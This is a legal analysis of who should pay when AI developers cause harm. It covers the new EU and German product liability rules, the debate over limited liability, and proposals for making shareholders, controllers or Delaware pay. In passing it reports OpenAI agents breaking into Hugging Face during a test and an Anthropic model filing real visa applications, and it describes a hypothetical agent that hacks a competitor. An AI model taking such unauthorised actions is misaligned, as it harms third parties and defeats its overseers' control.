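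The 1989 act still applies to products that reached the market by 8 December. The directive originally started a day later, which left a gap. *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), a correction in the EU's official journal (Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union), closed it. Many current AI models came out before 8 December, but developers change them so often that courts may have to decide when an updated model becomes a new product.

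#### What counts as a defective product

The old act covered movable objects and electricity, and lawyers disagreed about whether it also covered software downloaded or used online. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), settles the question by treating all software as a product, including AI systems, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The only exception is for free and open-source software developed or provided outside a business. A company that releases a model's weights as part of its business could not rely on this exception.

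Liability is strict, but the claimant must still show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the law requires or people may expect. Courts must consider how the product might foreseeably be used and what happens if it keeps learning after release.

A maker's liability normally depends on the product's condition when it reached the market. If the maker can still update the product, the relevant moment is when the product leaves the maker's control. An AI model that runs on the developer's own servers may never leave the developer's control, so the developer could be liable for a missing security update, or for a danger that researchers discovered a year after the release.

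A developer can still defend itself by proving that nobody could have detected the defect, given the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could be a serious obstacle for people harmed by frontier models, because the models' abilities sometimes surprise their developers. German law denies the defence to makers of approved genetically modified products when the genetic engineering caused the defect. Parliament did not make a similar exception for AI, although it could have.

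#### Evidence

A person harmed by an AI system usually does not know how the developer tested it. Under the new act, a claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and the court can keep trade secrets confidential. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury.

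Another rule seems well suited to AI cases. If the technology is so complex that a claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect, or that the defect caused the harm, the claimant only has to show that the defect or causation is probable. The developer can then try to prove the opposite.

German industry expects these rules to cost it money. The industry federation BDI warned of abusive lawsuits in the Bundestag's Lobbyregister (2026), and *Product liability extended*, from the national chamber of commerce DIHK, predicts that claimants will be more willing to sue. The federal government put the yearly cost of disclosure at about €26,000 across all companies, which suggests it expects very few such disputes. That estimate looks low if even one large AI case reaches the courts, but nobody can know until there are some judgments.

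#### The end of the €85 million cap

Under section 10 of the old act, a maker owed at most €85 million for all the deaths and injuries that one defect caused. If the claims came to €170 million, each victim received half of their claim. The new act removes this cap, along with a rule that made owners of damaged property bear the first €500 of the loss.

The change has a limited effect because the cap applied only to claims under the Product Liability Act. Victims could always claim more under the Civil Code if the manufacturer was at fault. Since a 1968 case about a contaminated chicken vaccine, courts have made the manufacturer of a defective product prove that it was not at fault, so the cap protected only manufacturers that could prove this.

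The act also excludes some harm that AI might do. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury (including recognised psychological illness), damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of private data. If a defective AI agent shut down a hundred factories without hurting anyone, the firms could not claim their lost profits under the act. Their claims would usually fail under the Civil Code too, because its main negligence rule covers harm to health and property but not purely financial loss.

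Some victims will have another company to sue. If a manufacturer builds a defective AI model into its product, the manufacturer and the developer are each liable for the full amount. When the developer is outside the EU, victims can also sue whoever imported the product or acts as the developer's authorised representative in the EU. The developer owes no less for a defect if a criminal also contributed to the harm, but a model is not defective merely because it was useful to a criminal.

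#### The withdrawn directive and Zech's proposals

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault led to the harmful output. The EU abandoned it in early 2025 (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, treats both directives as signs that European lawmakers recognised a gap in the law on AI harms. Only part of that gap has closed, but the abandoned directive would not have helped the factories in the example, because it left each country to decide which losses people can claim for.

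Herbert Zech, a German law professor, wanted to go further. In an expert report for the German Jurists' Conference and in *Liability for AI* (2021), Zech argued that liability should fall on whoever can control the risk, which for autonomous systems is often the manufacturer. Zech favoured strict liability over negligence because courts struggle to say what reasonable care would have been when a system learns and behaves unpredictably. For cases where many systems interact and nobody can trace the cause, Zech suggested a form of social insurance that would compensate victims without establishing who was responsible, as Germany already does for accidents at work.

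The new act moves partly in this direction, but it still requires a defect, which the kind of strict liability Zech had in mind would not.

### A GmbH that causes €50 million of harm

Suppose a GmbH with €25,000 of share capital sells a defective AI model that injures 200 people, each of whom is entitled to €250,000. The company owes them €50 million but has only €2 million in assets, no insurance and no other debts. The table ignores legal costs.

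| Situation | Who pays | What victims receive |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing German law** | | |
| Honest owners, proper accounts | The GmbH | €2 million |
| The controlling owner mixed their own money with the company's | The GmbH and that owner | Up to €50 million, depending on the owner's wealth |
| An owner had knowingly drained €5 million, making the company insolvent | The GmbH, after the owner returns the money | €7 million |
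| A parent has a profit transfer agreement with the GmbH | The GmbH, with money from the parent | €50 million if the parent can afford it |
| A manager was personally at fault for the injuries | The GmbH and the manager | €2 million plus whatever the manager or their insurer can pay |
| A large carmaker built the model into its cars | The GmbH and the carmaker | €50 million |
| **Rules for other technologies, if they applied to AI accidents** | | |
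| Controlling companies stay liable, as for dismantling nuclear plants | The GmbH and its parent | €50 million if there is a parent that can afford it |
| Compulsory cover, as for medicines | The insurer or bank | €50 million |
| A cap of €85 million without cover, as for genetic engineering | The GmbH | €2 million |

In the first case, each victim gets €10,000 of their €250,000. The new product liability act makes it easier for victims to win, but it does not give the GmbH any more money. Abolishing the €85 million cap makes no difference either, because the company runs out of money long before reaching it. Abolishing the cap could, however, cost a developer with €100 billion in assets a great deal.

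Whether victims are compensated depends on the kind of harm as well as the company's wealth. If the model had cost 200 businesses €250,000 each in lost profits, without injuring anyone or damaging property, the GmbH would probably owe them nothing unless it had a contract with them or had harmed them intentionally. A rich parent company or compulsory insurance would not help them, because the GmbH would have no liability for either to cover.

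## The case that existing company and accident law is enough

Some people think AI requires no change to limited liability or tort law. They argue that protecting shareholders lets companies raise money for expensive and uncertain research, and that a developer that can lose everything it owns in court already has good reason to be careful. Senior officials in the Trump administration defended the second argument in autumn 2026, but they discussed only what developers themselves should owe and did not mention shareholders.

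### Why protecting shareholders helps companies raise money

Easterbrook and Fischel (1985), in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, start from the fact that a large company brings together people with skills and people with money, who are seldom the same. Frontier AI is an extreme case, since few researchers could pay for a data centre and few investors could train a model. Investors must therefore trust managers they barely know, and Easterbrook and Fischel give six reasons why limited liability reduces the problems this causes.

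Limited liability means investors have less need to watch a company's managers. Someone who can lose only $10,000 won't spend $50,000 checking what the company does. If shareholders could lose their homes, they would check much more, and thousands of them would duplicate the same work. A pension fund with 0.1 per cent of an AI developer would probably learn little about whether its models were dangerous. The argument is weaker for Microsoft, which has a large stake in OpenAI and the staff to judge its safety work. Society might want an investor like that to look more closely.

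Limited liability also gives shareholders less need to watch each other. If creditors could collect a company's whole debt from any one owner, a wealthy investor in an AI start-up would have to worry whenever another investor sold their shares to somebody with no money. Limited liability makes the other owners' wealth irrelevant, but California's old pro rata rule largely did so too, because each owner owed only their own percentage of the debt.

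Limited liability lets every share in a company trade at one price. If owners were personally liable, a share would be worth less to a billionaire than to a student, because creditors could take more from the billionaire. Investors can then trade until the single price reflects what they know about the company, and everyone else can rely on it. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026 (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*), so this benefit may soon matter to an independent developer as well as to Alphabet.

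Freely tradable shares also allow takeovers, in which a buyer who thinks a company is badly run purchases enough shares to replace its managers. Such buyers are usually richer than the shareholders they buy from, so personal liability would deter them, especially from a company in trouble. This reason for limited liability is weaker in AI than in most industries. Alphabet's founders, for example, hold shares with ten votes each, which makes a hostile takeover very unlikely.

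The argument from diversification is stronger. Suppose someone with $1 million puts $10,000 into each of 100 companies, and each company has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that leaves it with enormous debts. Under limited liability, each disaster costs the investor $10,000. Without it, creditors could take everything the investor owns, and the investor would have almost a 10 per cent chance of losing the whole $1 million, compared with 0.1 per cent if they owned shares in just one of the companies. Because diversifying would increase this risk, investors would hold fewer companies and demand a higher return from each, which would be a serious problem for a developer seeking billions of dollars from pension funds.

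Finally, shareholders who spread their money across many companies want managers to take worthwhile risks. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and has a 20 per cent chance of producing a model worth $10 billion. The run would produce $2 billion of value on average, so these shareholders want it to go ahead even though it will probably fail. If failure could bankrupt the company and let creditors take the shareholders' homes, the shareholders would prefer managers to turn it down. Easterbrook and Fischel consider the extra investment in worthwhile projects the real benefit of limited liability.

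The size of these benefits is unclear. Weinstein found no detectable effect on shareholder wealth when California gave up pro rata liability, which suggests that a milder form of owners' liability may do little damage. Easterbrook and Fischel themselves thought the legal rule probably mattered little where insurance markets worked well, because companies could achieve much the same result by contract.

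### What a rich developer can already lose

Limited liability does not reduce what the company itself owes, so a developer with $200 billion in assets already has a great deal to lose in court. In Shavell's model, a strictly liable developer whose assets exceed any harm it could cause has as much reason to take care as society would want. Abolishing limited liability for such a company would therefore gain nothing.

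Defenders of existing law can add that courts do not need a new statute to handle a new technology. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that American judges, juries and scholars built modern product liability largely without legislatures, and that no statute exempts software in general. Courts have begun to apply product liability to software. A federal appeals court allowed a claim against Snap, a messaging company, over a feature that showed users how fast they were moving and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. Ball sees this flexibility as a threat to the AI industry, but it supports the view that the law can adapt.

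Ball also explains why software companies have rarely had to pay. Most tort law deals with physical harm, and lawyers have struggled to say what reasonable care means in software development. Customers also accept contracts in which the developer disclaims liability. American product liability is less strict than the term "strict liability" suggests. In 1998 the American Law Institute, whose guidance many judges follow, recommended judging a product's design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence.

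### The Trump administration's reliance on liability

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser and now co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, argued in September 2026 that product liability should discipline AI developers. He opposed the alternative of requiring government approval for models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. But 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese report on a Bloomberg interview, describes him as open to transparency rules and to audits by genuinely independent firms.

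On 15 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the best way to guarantee safety was to make developers "liable for what they build and generate". He urged Congress to refuse them a liability exemption. His claim that they were asking for one was only partly accurate. Bracken (2026) reports in *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations between companies. The waiver was from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, and would not have reduced what Anthropic owed to anyone its models injured. OpenAI, however, had backed an Illinois bill that would limit liability for harm caused by AI.

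Bessent later blamed OpenAI's management for an incident in July, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, quotes Bessent as saying that the government could not absolve developers of responsibility. Bessent was making a political judgment about fault. A court would hold OpenAI's managers personally liable for damages only if they had committed a tort themselves.

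The administration also threatened to act itself. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models, which was supposed to fill in a practice form, had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump had set up the month before, responded that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. It did not say what would happen to companies that didn't (Eastland 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

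Five weeks later the task force took a softer line. An unnamed official said it had advised agencies at a meeting on 12 November to limit their penalties for at least a year, because fear of enforcement was discouraging companies from sharing information, 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026) reported. The leniency would cover companies that report security problems voluntarily and in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026). It would apply only to regulators' penalties, so an injured person could still sue. But the change points to a problem with relying on liability, because a company that expects to pay for every incident has a reason to keep incidents quiet, and people cannot sue over harm they never trace to an AI model.

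Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, agrees with the administration that developers should pay for the damage they cause, but objects to using this as an argument against regulation. Marcus seems right that liability and regulation are compatible, and Sacks's own support for audits implies the same.

### Harm for which nobody may be liable

Legal experts doubt that existing law covers some of the incidents that worried officials. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, which is a problem when an AI agent acts on its own. Suppose a user asks an agent to collect market data, and the agent breaks into a competitor's computers to get it. The user wanted the data and the developer wanted to sell a capable agent,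 but neither meant to hack anyone.

The competitor could sue for negligence instead, which does not require intent, but it would then have to show who had been careless. The developer could blame the user's instructions, and the user could blame the way the developer trained the AI. Eastland reports that few precedents establish who pays for damage by rogue agents, or how careful developers have to be.

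This kind of dispute would make a case slower and more expensive, but it need not leave the victim with nothing, because courts often deal with accidents that several people helped to cause. The more serious gap appears when the developer and user have both taken reasonable care, because under a negligence rule neither owes anything. Even if one of them was careless, American courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial loss.

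Stanciuc quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law in Houston, as saying that "no one could be liable under current law" for some things agents do that would be criminal if a person did them. This is plausible for the competitor in the example, but less plausible for someone an agent physically injures, because negligence and product liability law both cover injuries. The Hugging Face break-in falls between these two cases. OpenAI was running its own agents, so it could not blame a customer, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that somebody intended the intrusion.

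Several members of Congress think these gaps need new legislation. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a bill that would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Changing limited liability would not close the gaps, because when a company owes nothing, its owners have no debt to share.

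### Lenders can bargain, but accident victims cannot

When a developer is clearly liable but cannot pay in full, Easterbrook and Fischel's reasoning works much better for some creditors than for others. A bank that lends a developer $1 billion, and sees a 1 per cent chance each year of losing it all, can charge about $10 million a year extra. It can also use the loan agreement to forbid certain risky conduct. The developer pays for the risk in advance and can borrow more cheaply if it becomes safer.

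Easterbrook and Fischel say employees, suppliers and consumers are in the same position, because they too can ask for better terms. They argue that the market price can protect even people who know little about the risk, as long as someone well informed, such as a union, helped set it. This is hard to believe of people who use a free chatbot, because they have no price to bargain over and few could estimate the chance that its developer will go bankrupt.

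Bystanders, such as a hospital that a stranger's AI agent shuts down, cannot bargain. Easterbrook and Fischel accept that this is "a real cost of limited liability" and say that nobody had the data to measure it.

The training run was expected to make $1 billion for the company's owners. Suppose it also carries a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion of harm to strangers. The expected harm is $5 billion, so the project is bad for society. But a strictly liable company with $20 billion in assets would count only $200 million of that harm, and its shareholders would still expect to gain $800 million. Limited liability encourages them to fund this project for the same reason that it encourages them to fund good ones. Ending it would only partly solve the problem because, as Easterbrook and Fischel point out, owners can run out of money too.

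Defenders of existing law mainly reply that companies often buy insurance coverage that exceeds their own net worth. Managers cannot spread their careers over many companies as shareholders spread their money, so a company that an accident could bankrupt has to pay its managers more. Insurance may be cheaper than that extra pay. The insurer, unlike the hospital, can also charge a dangerous company more.

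Easterbrook and Fischel themselves say this reply is weakest for very large losses. A company may find it cheaper to pay its managers extra and keep few assets. Insurers exclude enormous losses, and may refuse to cover risks likely to produce many claims at once. Frontier AI could easily have both problems, since millions of people use the same model and a single flaw might harm thousands of them in a week.

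Easterbrook and Fischel also treat the survival of limited liability as evidence that it is efficient. Banks often demand personal guarantees from the owners of small companies. They could demand them from shareholders in large companies if this were worthwhile, but they generally do not. This is good evidence that limited liability suits lenders and large companies, but almost no evidence of how it affects accident victims, who never had the chance to ask for a guarantee. Limited liability could survive just as well if it left strangers to bear some of the losses.

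In 1985, Easterbrook and Fischel argued that courts reduced the losses limited liability leaves with accident victims by piercing the corporate veil more readily for them than for lenders. Thompson's 1991 count of cases found that courts pierced it less often for accident victims.

Easterbrook and Fischel's case for limited liability is also much weaker for parent companies than for individual investors. If people harmed by Google DeepMind's AI could claim against Alphabet, Alphabet's shareholders would still risk only what they had paid for their shares, and could still diversify and trade. Easterbrook and Fischel nonetheless oppose making parents liable in every case. They argue that if a taxi group had to pay for accidents caused by each of its one-cab companies, independent one-cab companies would have lower costs than the group, even though the independents tend to carry less insurance.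 Similarly, a rule that applied only to parent companies would favour small independent AI developers over DeepMind, and might encourage Alphabet to sell off its riskiest projects.

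## The case for making owners or controllers pay

A rule that held every shareholder liable, from Alphabet down to someone with a single share, would not give groups this reason to sell off risky projects. Hansmann and Kraakman proposed such a rule in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991). Their rule covers only tort claims, so lenders would still have no claim on shareholders.

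Two newer proposals would make different parties pay. LoPucki (2026), in *Against Limited Liability*, would hold only those who control the company liable, while Andrew Verstein would hold the state that incorporated it liable. All three proposals leave the company's own liability unchanged and matter only once the company has run out of money.

### Pro rata liability

Suppose an AI developer worth $1 trillion causes so much harm that $200 billion of damages remain unpaid after victims have taken everything it has. Under pro rata liability, each shareholder owes a percentage of the $200 billion equal to the percentage of the company they owned. Someone who held $10,000 of its shares loses the $10,000 and owes another $2,000. An investor who held 1 per cent owes $2 billion.

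Each partner in an ordinary partnership can owe the whole debt, which is a much harsher rule than pro rata liability. Hansmann and Kraakman give the example of a hotel company in which a wealthy investor owns 5 per cent and two hoteliers with no money own the rest. A fire leaves $200 million owed to victims unpaid. The investor would owe all of it under the partnership rule but only $10 million under pro rata liability, so the victims would go without the other $190 million. Hansmann and Kraakman accept this shortfall because pro rata liability spares shareholders from watching each other's wealth.

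Pro rata liability also answers much of Easterbrook and Fischel's argument about diversification. A diversified investor with $10,000 in each of 100 companies would lose $12,000 instead of $10,000 if one company failed and left unpaid damages equal to a fifth of its value. Hansmann and Kraakman thought that even a catastrophe was unlikely to leave a listed company's shareholders owing more than about five times its value. At that level the investor would lose $60,000 out of $1 million, so diversifying would still make sense. Five times may be too low for AI, though, since some of the disasters people worry about would cost far more than $5 trillion.

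#### Which shareholders owe the money

The rule needs a date for deciding which shareholders are liable. If courts used the date of their judgment, shareholders would sell during the trial, perhaps to people with no money. If courts used the date of the harm, they would struggle with injuries that develop over decades, such as asbestos diseases. Hansmann and Kraakman would use the earliest of three dates: when victims file their claims, when managers learn that claims are very likely, or when the company dissolves without a successor.

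Suppose an AI agent damages several hospitals' computers on 1 March. On 10 March, the developer's managers trace the damage to their model and realise that the hospitals will sue, which they do in June. Whoever held shares on 10 March owes any unpaid damages, even if they sold in April. People who bought in April owe nothing, so trading can continue. If the managers kept quiet, a court could set the date afterwards, and Hansmann and Kraakman want it to choose the earliest plausible date.

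Hansmann and Kraakman would also change how a bankrupt company's own money is divided. Suppose a bankrupt developer has $100 billion and owes $60 billion to lenders without collateral and $100 billion to accident victims. At present, the two groups would share the money in proportion to their claims, so the victims would get $62.5 billion. Hansmann and Kraakman would pay the lenders in full, leaving the victims with $40 billion and a claim against shareholders for the other $60 billion. The victims would be better off than they are now only if courts could collect more than $22.5 billion from shareholders, and worse off if courts collected less.

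#### How it would make a company more careful

Most shareholders have no say in how a company tests its products, so pro rata liability has to work mainly through the share price. Investors would pay less for shares that might bring them large bills. Hansmann and Kraakman (1992) explain in *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability* that a low share price puts pressure on managers by inviting a takeover.

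That threat is empty where founders hold most of the votes, as at Alphabet. A low share price would still hurt such a company, because developers pay their staff partly in shares and sell new shares to buy computing power. But the pressure would be weaker than Hansmann and Kraakman had in mind.

### Could courts collect from scattered shareholders?

Anthropic's first public share sale, in November 2026, shows how scattered a developer's shareholders can be. The company set aside up to 20 per cent of the shares on offer for ordinary investors (Revell 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). It priced the shares at $83, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). If Anthropic one day left $200 billion unpaid, someone with ten shares would owe about $110 as a proportional share.

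LoPucki warns that collecting from a large company's shareholders might take hundreds of thousands of separate lawsuits, and nobody would bring one for $110. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that bankruptcy trustees already collect debts from thousands of people at a time. The only real question in each case would be whether the person held shares on the relevant date, and anyone who contested the bill and lost would also pay the cost of collecting it. Courts could also collect a great deal from a fairly short list of institutions, which already owned about 45 per cent of American shares when Hansmann and Kraakman wrote.

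Pro rata liability would hurt small investors less than one might expect, because limited liability does little for those with all their savings in one company. Hansmann and Kraakman imagine a widower who has put all his savings into an oil company worth $30 billion. A court orders the company to pay $40 billion for a spill, and he loses everything despite limited liability. Under pro rata liability he would owe a further third of what he had invested, but he would have nothing left to pay it with. The rule would be harder on someone who owns a house and has half their savings in one company. Many AI employees are in roughly this position, because their employers pay them in shares.

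#### Grundfest's objection

Joseph Grundfest, a law professor, argued in 1992 that under pro rata liability, shares in dangerous companies would move to people whom courts could not reach, such as investors in countries that refuse to enforce American judgments. Other investors could use financial contracts to get much the same returns without owning the shares. Shareholders would still be legally liable, but victims would have almost nobody to collect from.

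Hansmann and Kraakman (1992), in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?*, consider how investors might try to avoid shareholder liability. A company might raise most of its money from bonds that investors can later convert into shares. The remaining shareholders would still owe the full amount, so the scheme works only if they have no money that claimants could collect. If a large company had such an unusual structure, a court could treat the bondholders as shareholders. It could do the same to investors in a fund set up purely to hold risky shares.

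Hansmann and Kraakman admit that foreign investors are the hardest case. They suggest that in risky industries, at least 60 per cent of shareholders should be American residents, institutions with substantial American assets, or investors from countries that have agreed by treaty to let American courts collect. Heavily insured companies would be exempt. They chose 60 per cent arbitrarily and say another figure might work better. Such a rule might be enforceable, but it would hinder any developer that wanted to raise most of its money from foreign state funds.

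#### Alexander's objection

An American state that adopted pro rata liability on its own might also be unable to enforce it against shareholders in other states. Janet Cooper Alexander, another law professor, argued that the law of the state of incorporation decides whether shareholders owe anything. Alexander also thought the Constitution prevented one state's courts from making passive shareholders in other states pay.

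To illustrate this, Hansmann and Kraakman imagine a gas leak at a chemical plant in Illinois, which has adopted pro rata liability. The courts award victims $10 billion. The subsidiary that owns the plant has $20 million, and its parent, a Delaware company, has $5 billion. If Illinois law applies, the parent pays everything it has and its shareholders owe nearly $5 billion more. A Massachusetts investor with $50,000 of the parent's shares would lose them and owe almost another $50,000. If Alexander is right, the parent and its shareholders owe nothing, and the victims share $20 million.

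The US Supreme Court let California apply its old pro rata rule to shareholders in other states, which supports Hansmann and Kraakman. But they concede that the law is unsettled, and all three professors agree that Congress could avoid the problem with a federal statute, so the dispute is mostly about whether a single state could try pro rata liability first. Hansmann and Kraakman claim to have shown only that courts could make pro rata liability work, not that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

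### Controller liability

LoPucki, who calls limited liability for torts "one of mankind's dumbest mistakes", wants a federal statute that would hold far fewer people liable. Those who control a company would owe the damages it cannot pay, and everyone else would keep limited liability. In the $1 trillion example, the person with $10,000 of shares could lose the shares' value but would owe nothing more. A founder who controlled the company could owe the whole $200 billion, and victims could usually recover it through a single lawsuit.

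Nina Mendelson, a law professor, suggested in 2002 that shareholders with the capacity to control a company should pay for its torts. LoPucki would instead hold liable whoever actually controlled the company, including people who owned no shares. A lender that used its loan agreement to dictate a developer's release dates might therefore count as a controller, while a majority shareholder who never intervened might not.

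An owner could reduce their risk of liability by staying out of safety decisions, as under the American and English rules on parent companies. Mendelson's test is better here because an owner who could have stopped a dangerous release would have to pay whether or not they got involved.

Under LoPucki's proposal, whoever controlled the company when it committed the wrongful act would pay, even if the harm came later. A founder who approved a dangerous model in January and sold the company in March would still pay if the model injured people in June. If liability depended on who was in control in June, founders could escape it by selling quickly, and a buyer who had done nothing wrong would have to pay.

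In AI cases, it may be hard to say when the wrongful act occurred. A developer might train a model carelessly one year, release it the next, and ignore a warning about it the year after, with different people in charge each time. Under strict liability, there may be no wrongful act at all.

To reach foreign owners, LoPucki would make controllers of any business operating in the United States accept the authority of American courts. Those courts would decide the claims, so victims could win without a foreign court's approval. A controller who relied on foreign law to avoid paying could no longer do business in the United States, and the U.S. government could impose diplomatic sanctions on a foreign government that protected that controller. This would put real pressure on a foreign parent that wanted American customers, but almost none on a Chinese developer that let anyone download its model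 for free and sold nothing in the United States.

### Who would pay at today's AI developers

Anthropic has separated ownership from control almost completely. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven co-founders jointly control a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters but no right to profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board through another special share, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company.

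Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. That is roughly 1.3 per cent of the company. Amazon and Google own non-voting shares.

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of OpenAI and Microsoft owns 27 per cent, according to *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026). The foundation controls the board through a special share and would keep that control even if it sold its whole stake (Bracy, 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*).

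Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a narrow majority of the votes at Alphabet together, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta. In both companies, the founders' share of the votes is much larger than their share of the business.

The table assumes that each developer has spent everything it had and still owes $200 billion.

| Developer | Pro rata liability | Controller liability |
|---|---|---|
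| Anthropic | About $2.7 billion from each founder; the rest from Amazon, Google and other shareholders | Probably some or all of the founders |
| OpenAI | $52 billion from the foundation, $54 billion from Microsoft, $94 billion from others | Perhaps the foundation |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, then Alphabet's shareholders | Alphabet, then perhaps Page and Brin |
| Meta | All shareholders, including Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg |

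Pro rata liability is clear, but it would make many shareholders pay who had no influence over the company. Anthropic's filing warns that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The mismatch between liability and control will probably grow, because each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. After giving that much away, a founder would owe about $500 million instead of $2.7 billion, but the seven founders would still have 50.1 per cent of the votes.

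Controller liability avoids this mismatch, but it is not obvious who controls Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run the company indefinitely through the Class F share, and notes that they can overrule the trust if employees agree. A court would still have to decide whether all seven founders controlled the release of a particular model, or only those who managed the company, such as chief executive Dario Amodei. If the founders cannot agree how to vote, the Class F share follows the public shareholders' votes, and it may be impossible to say who is in control. The share disappears if fewer than three founders remain involved for 90 days.

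The trust is a harder case because it can replace most of the directors. But Popular AI (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that, according to the filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. It would probably not be liable under LoPucki's test unless it used its power to force a decision. Mendelson's idea of capacity to control might well cover it if extended beyond ordinary shareholders. Making the trust pay would be a mistake in any case, because its special share has no economic value and few people would agree to be trustees if they could personally owe billions for a job meant to make the company safer.

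OpenAI raises a similar problem. If appointing the board counts as control, the foundation pays. If it doesn't, a court would have to look for someone else who ran the company in practice, such as its senior executives. It is uncertain whether a salaried manager would count, because LoPucki emphasizes beneficial owners. Microsoft is the shareholder best able to pay, but it would probably pay nothing unless it had directed OpenAI's decisions.

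Page and Brin could outvote everyone else at Alphabet, but neither is its chief executive, so whether they would have to pay would depend on how involved they had been in DeepMind's work. Zuckerberg is the only straightforward case, because he has most of Meta's votes and runs the company.

#### Controllers may have little left

Even where the controller is obvious, there may not be much to collect. In Anthropic's case, controller liability would matter only if the company had gone bankrupt, and by then a founder's 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the November price, would be worthless. The OpenAI Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), but an accident that ruined OpenAI would destroy most of that value too.

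This also limits how much more careful the rule would make founders. Someone with $20 billion in a developer and $1 billion elsewhere already stands to lose the $20 billion if the developer fails. Controller liability would put the other $1 billion at risk too. The rule would make a much bigger difference to a founder who had sold or given away most of their shares while keeping control, and to a parent such as Alphabet, which has large businesses besides AI.

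Pro rata liability draws on far more wealth than controller liability because it reaches shareholders such as pension funds, Microsoft and Amazon, which hold most of their money outside the AI developers. Victims would therefore recover more under it if courts could collect. Controller liability concentrates the risk on people who can change what the company does. A legislature could combine the two by making controllers pay first and other shareholders cover the remainder, but it would then have to both solve the collection problem and define control.

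### Making the state of incorporation pay

In *Incorporating Responsibility*, Verstein (2024) proposes that Delaware pay tort victims when a Delaware company cannot. All shareholders would keep their limited liability. Verstein argues that this is fair because Delaware earns about $2 billion a year from incorporating companies, and attracts them partly by protecting their owners from claims by victims who mostly live elsewhere.

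A state that might have to pay would have a reason to care about those victims. It could charge riskier companies higher fees, or require them to buy insurance or have their risks audited every year. States would compete to find rules that prevent accidents cheaply, instead of competing to protect owners as they do now.

Space law offers a precedent. Under an international treaty, if a private company's satellite falls and injures someone on the ground, the country that launched it or allowed the launch from its territory must pay, even if that country had no control over the satellite.

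Verstein answers the objection that Delaware's taxpayers did nothing wrong by arguing that they have profited from the system. Verstein adds that a $1 billion bill would come to about $1,000 per resident, half of what the state earned per resident from company fees in 2022. Companies would have no new reason to be careless if a state paid for their accidents, because shareholders already avoid those costs.

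These replies work well for a bankrupt petrol station that has polluted its neighbours' land, which is closer to the cases Verstein mainly has in mind. They don't work for frontier AI, because Delaware couldn't pay for a large enough disaster either. A $200 billion bill for harm caused by one AI developer incorporated there would equal a century of the state's income from incorporations, or almost $200,000 per resident.

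The proposal might do more good before an accident than after one. Faced with a possible $200 billion bill, Delaware would probably require AI developers to carry a lot of insurance or refuse to incorporate them. Any other state that incorporated them would face the same risk. But this would leave much of AI safety policy to whichever state legislature was willing to deal with it, and nothing suggests that Delaware's is especially well placed to judge AI models.

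### Proposals aimed at AI

No legislature has taken up any of these three proposals for AI developers. The bills before Congress on rogue agents concern what developers and operators themselves owe. Outside AI, Germany's 2017 act on dismantling nuclear plants imposes controller liability. A 2019 American bill would have restricted limited liability for private equity firms, which buy companies largely with borrowed money, but Congress did not pass it. Credit Slips' *Private Equity's Abuse of Limited Liability* (2019) criticised the common assumption that nobody would take risks without limited liability, which it called a subsidy to investors at the expense of accident victims and others.

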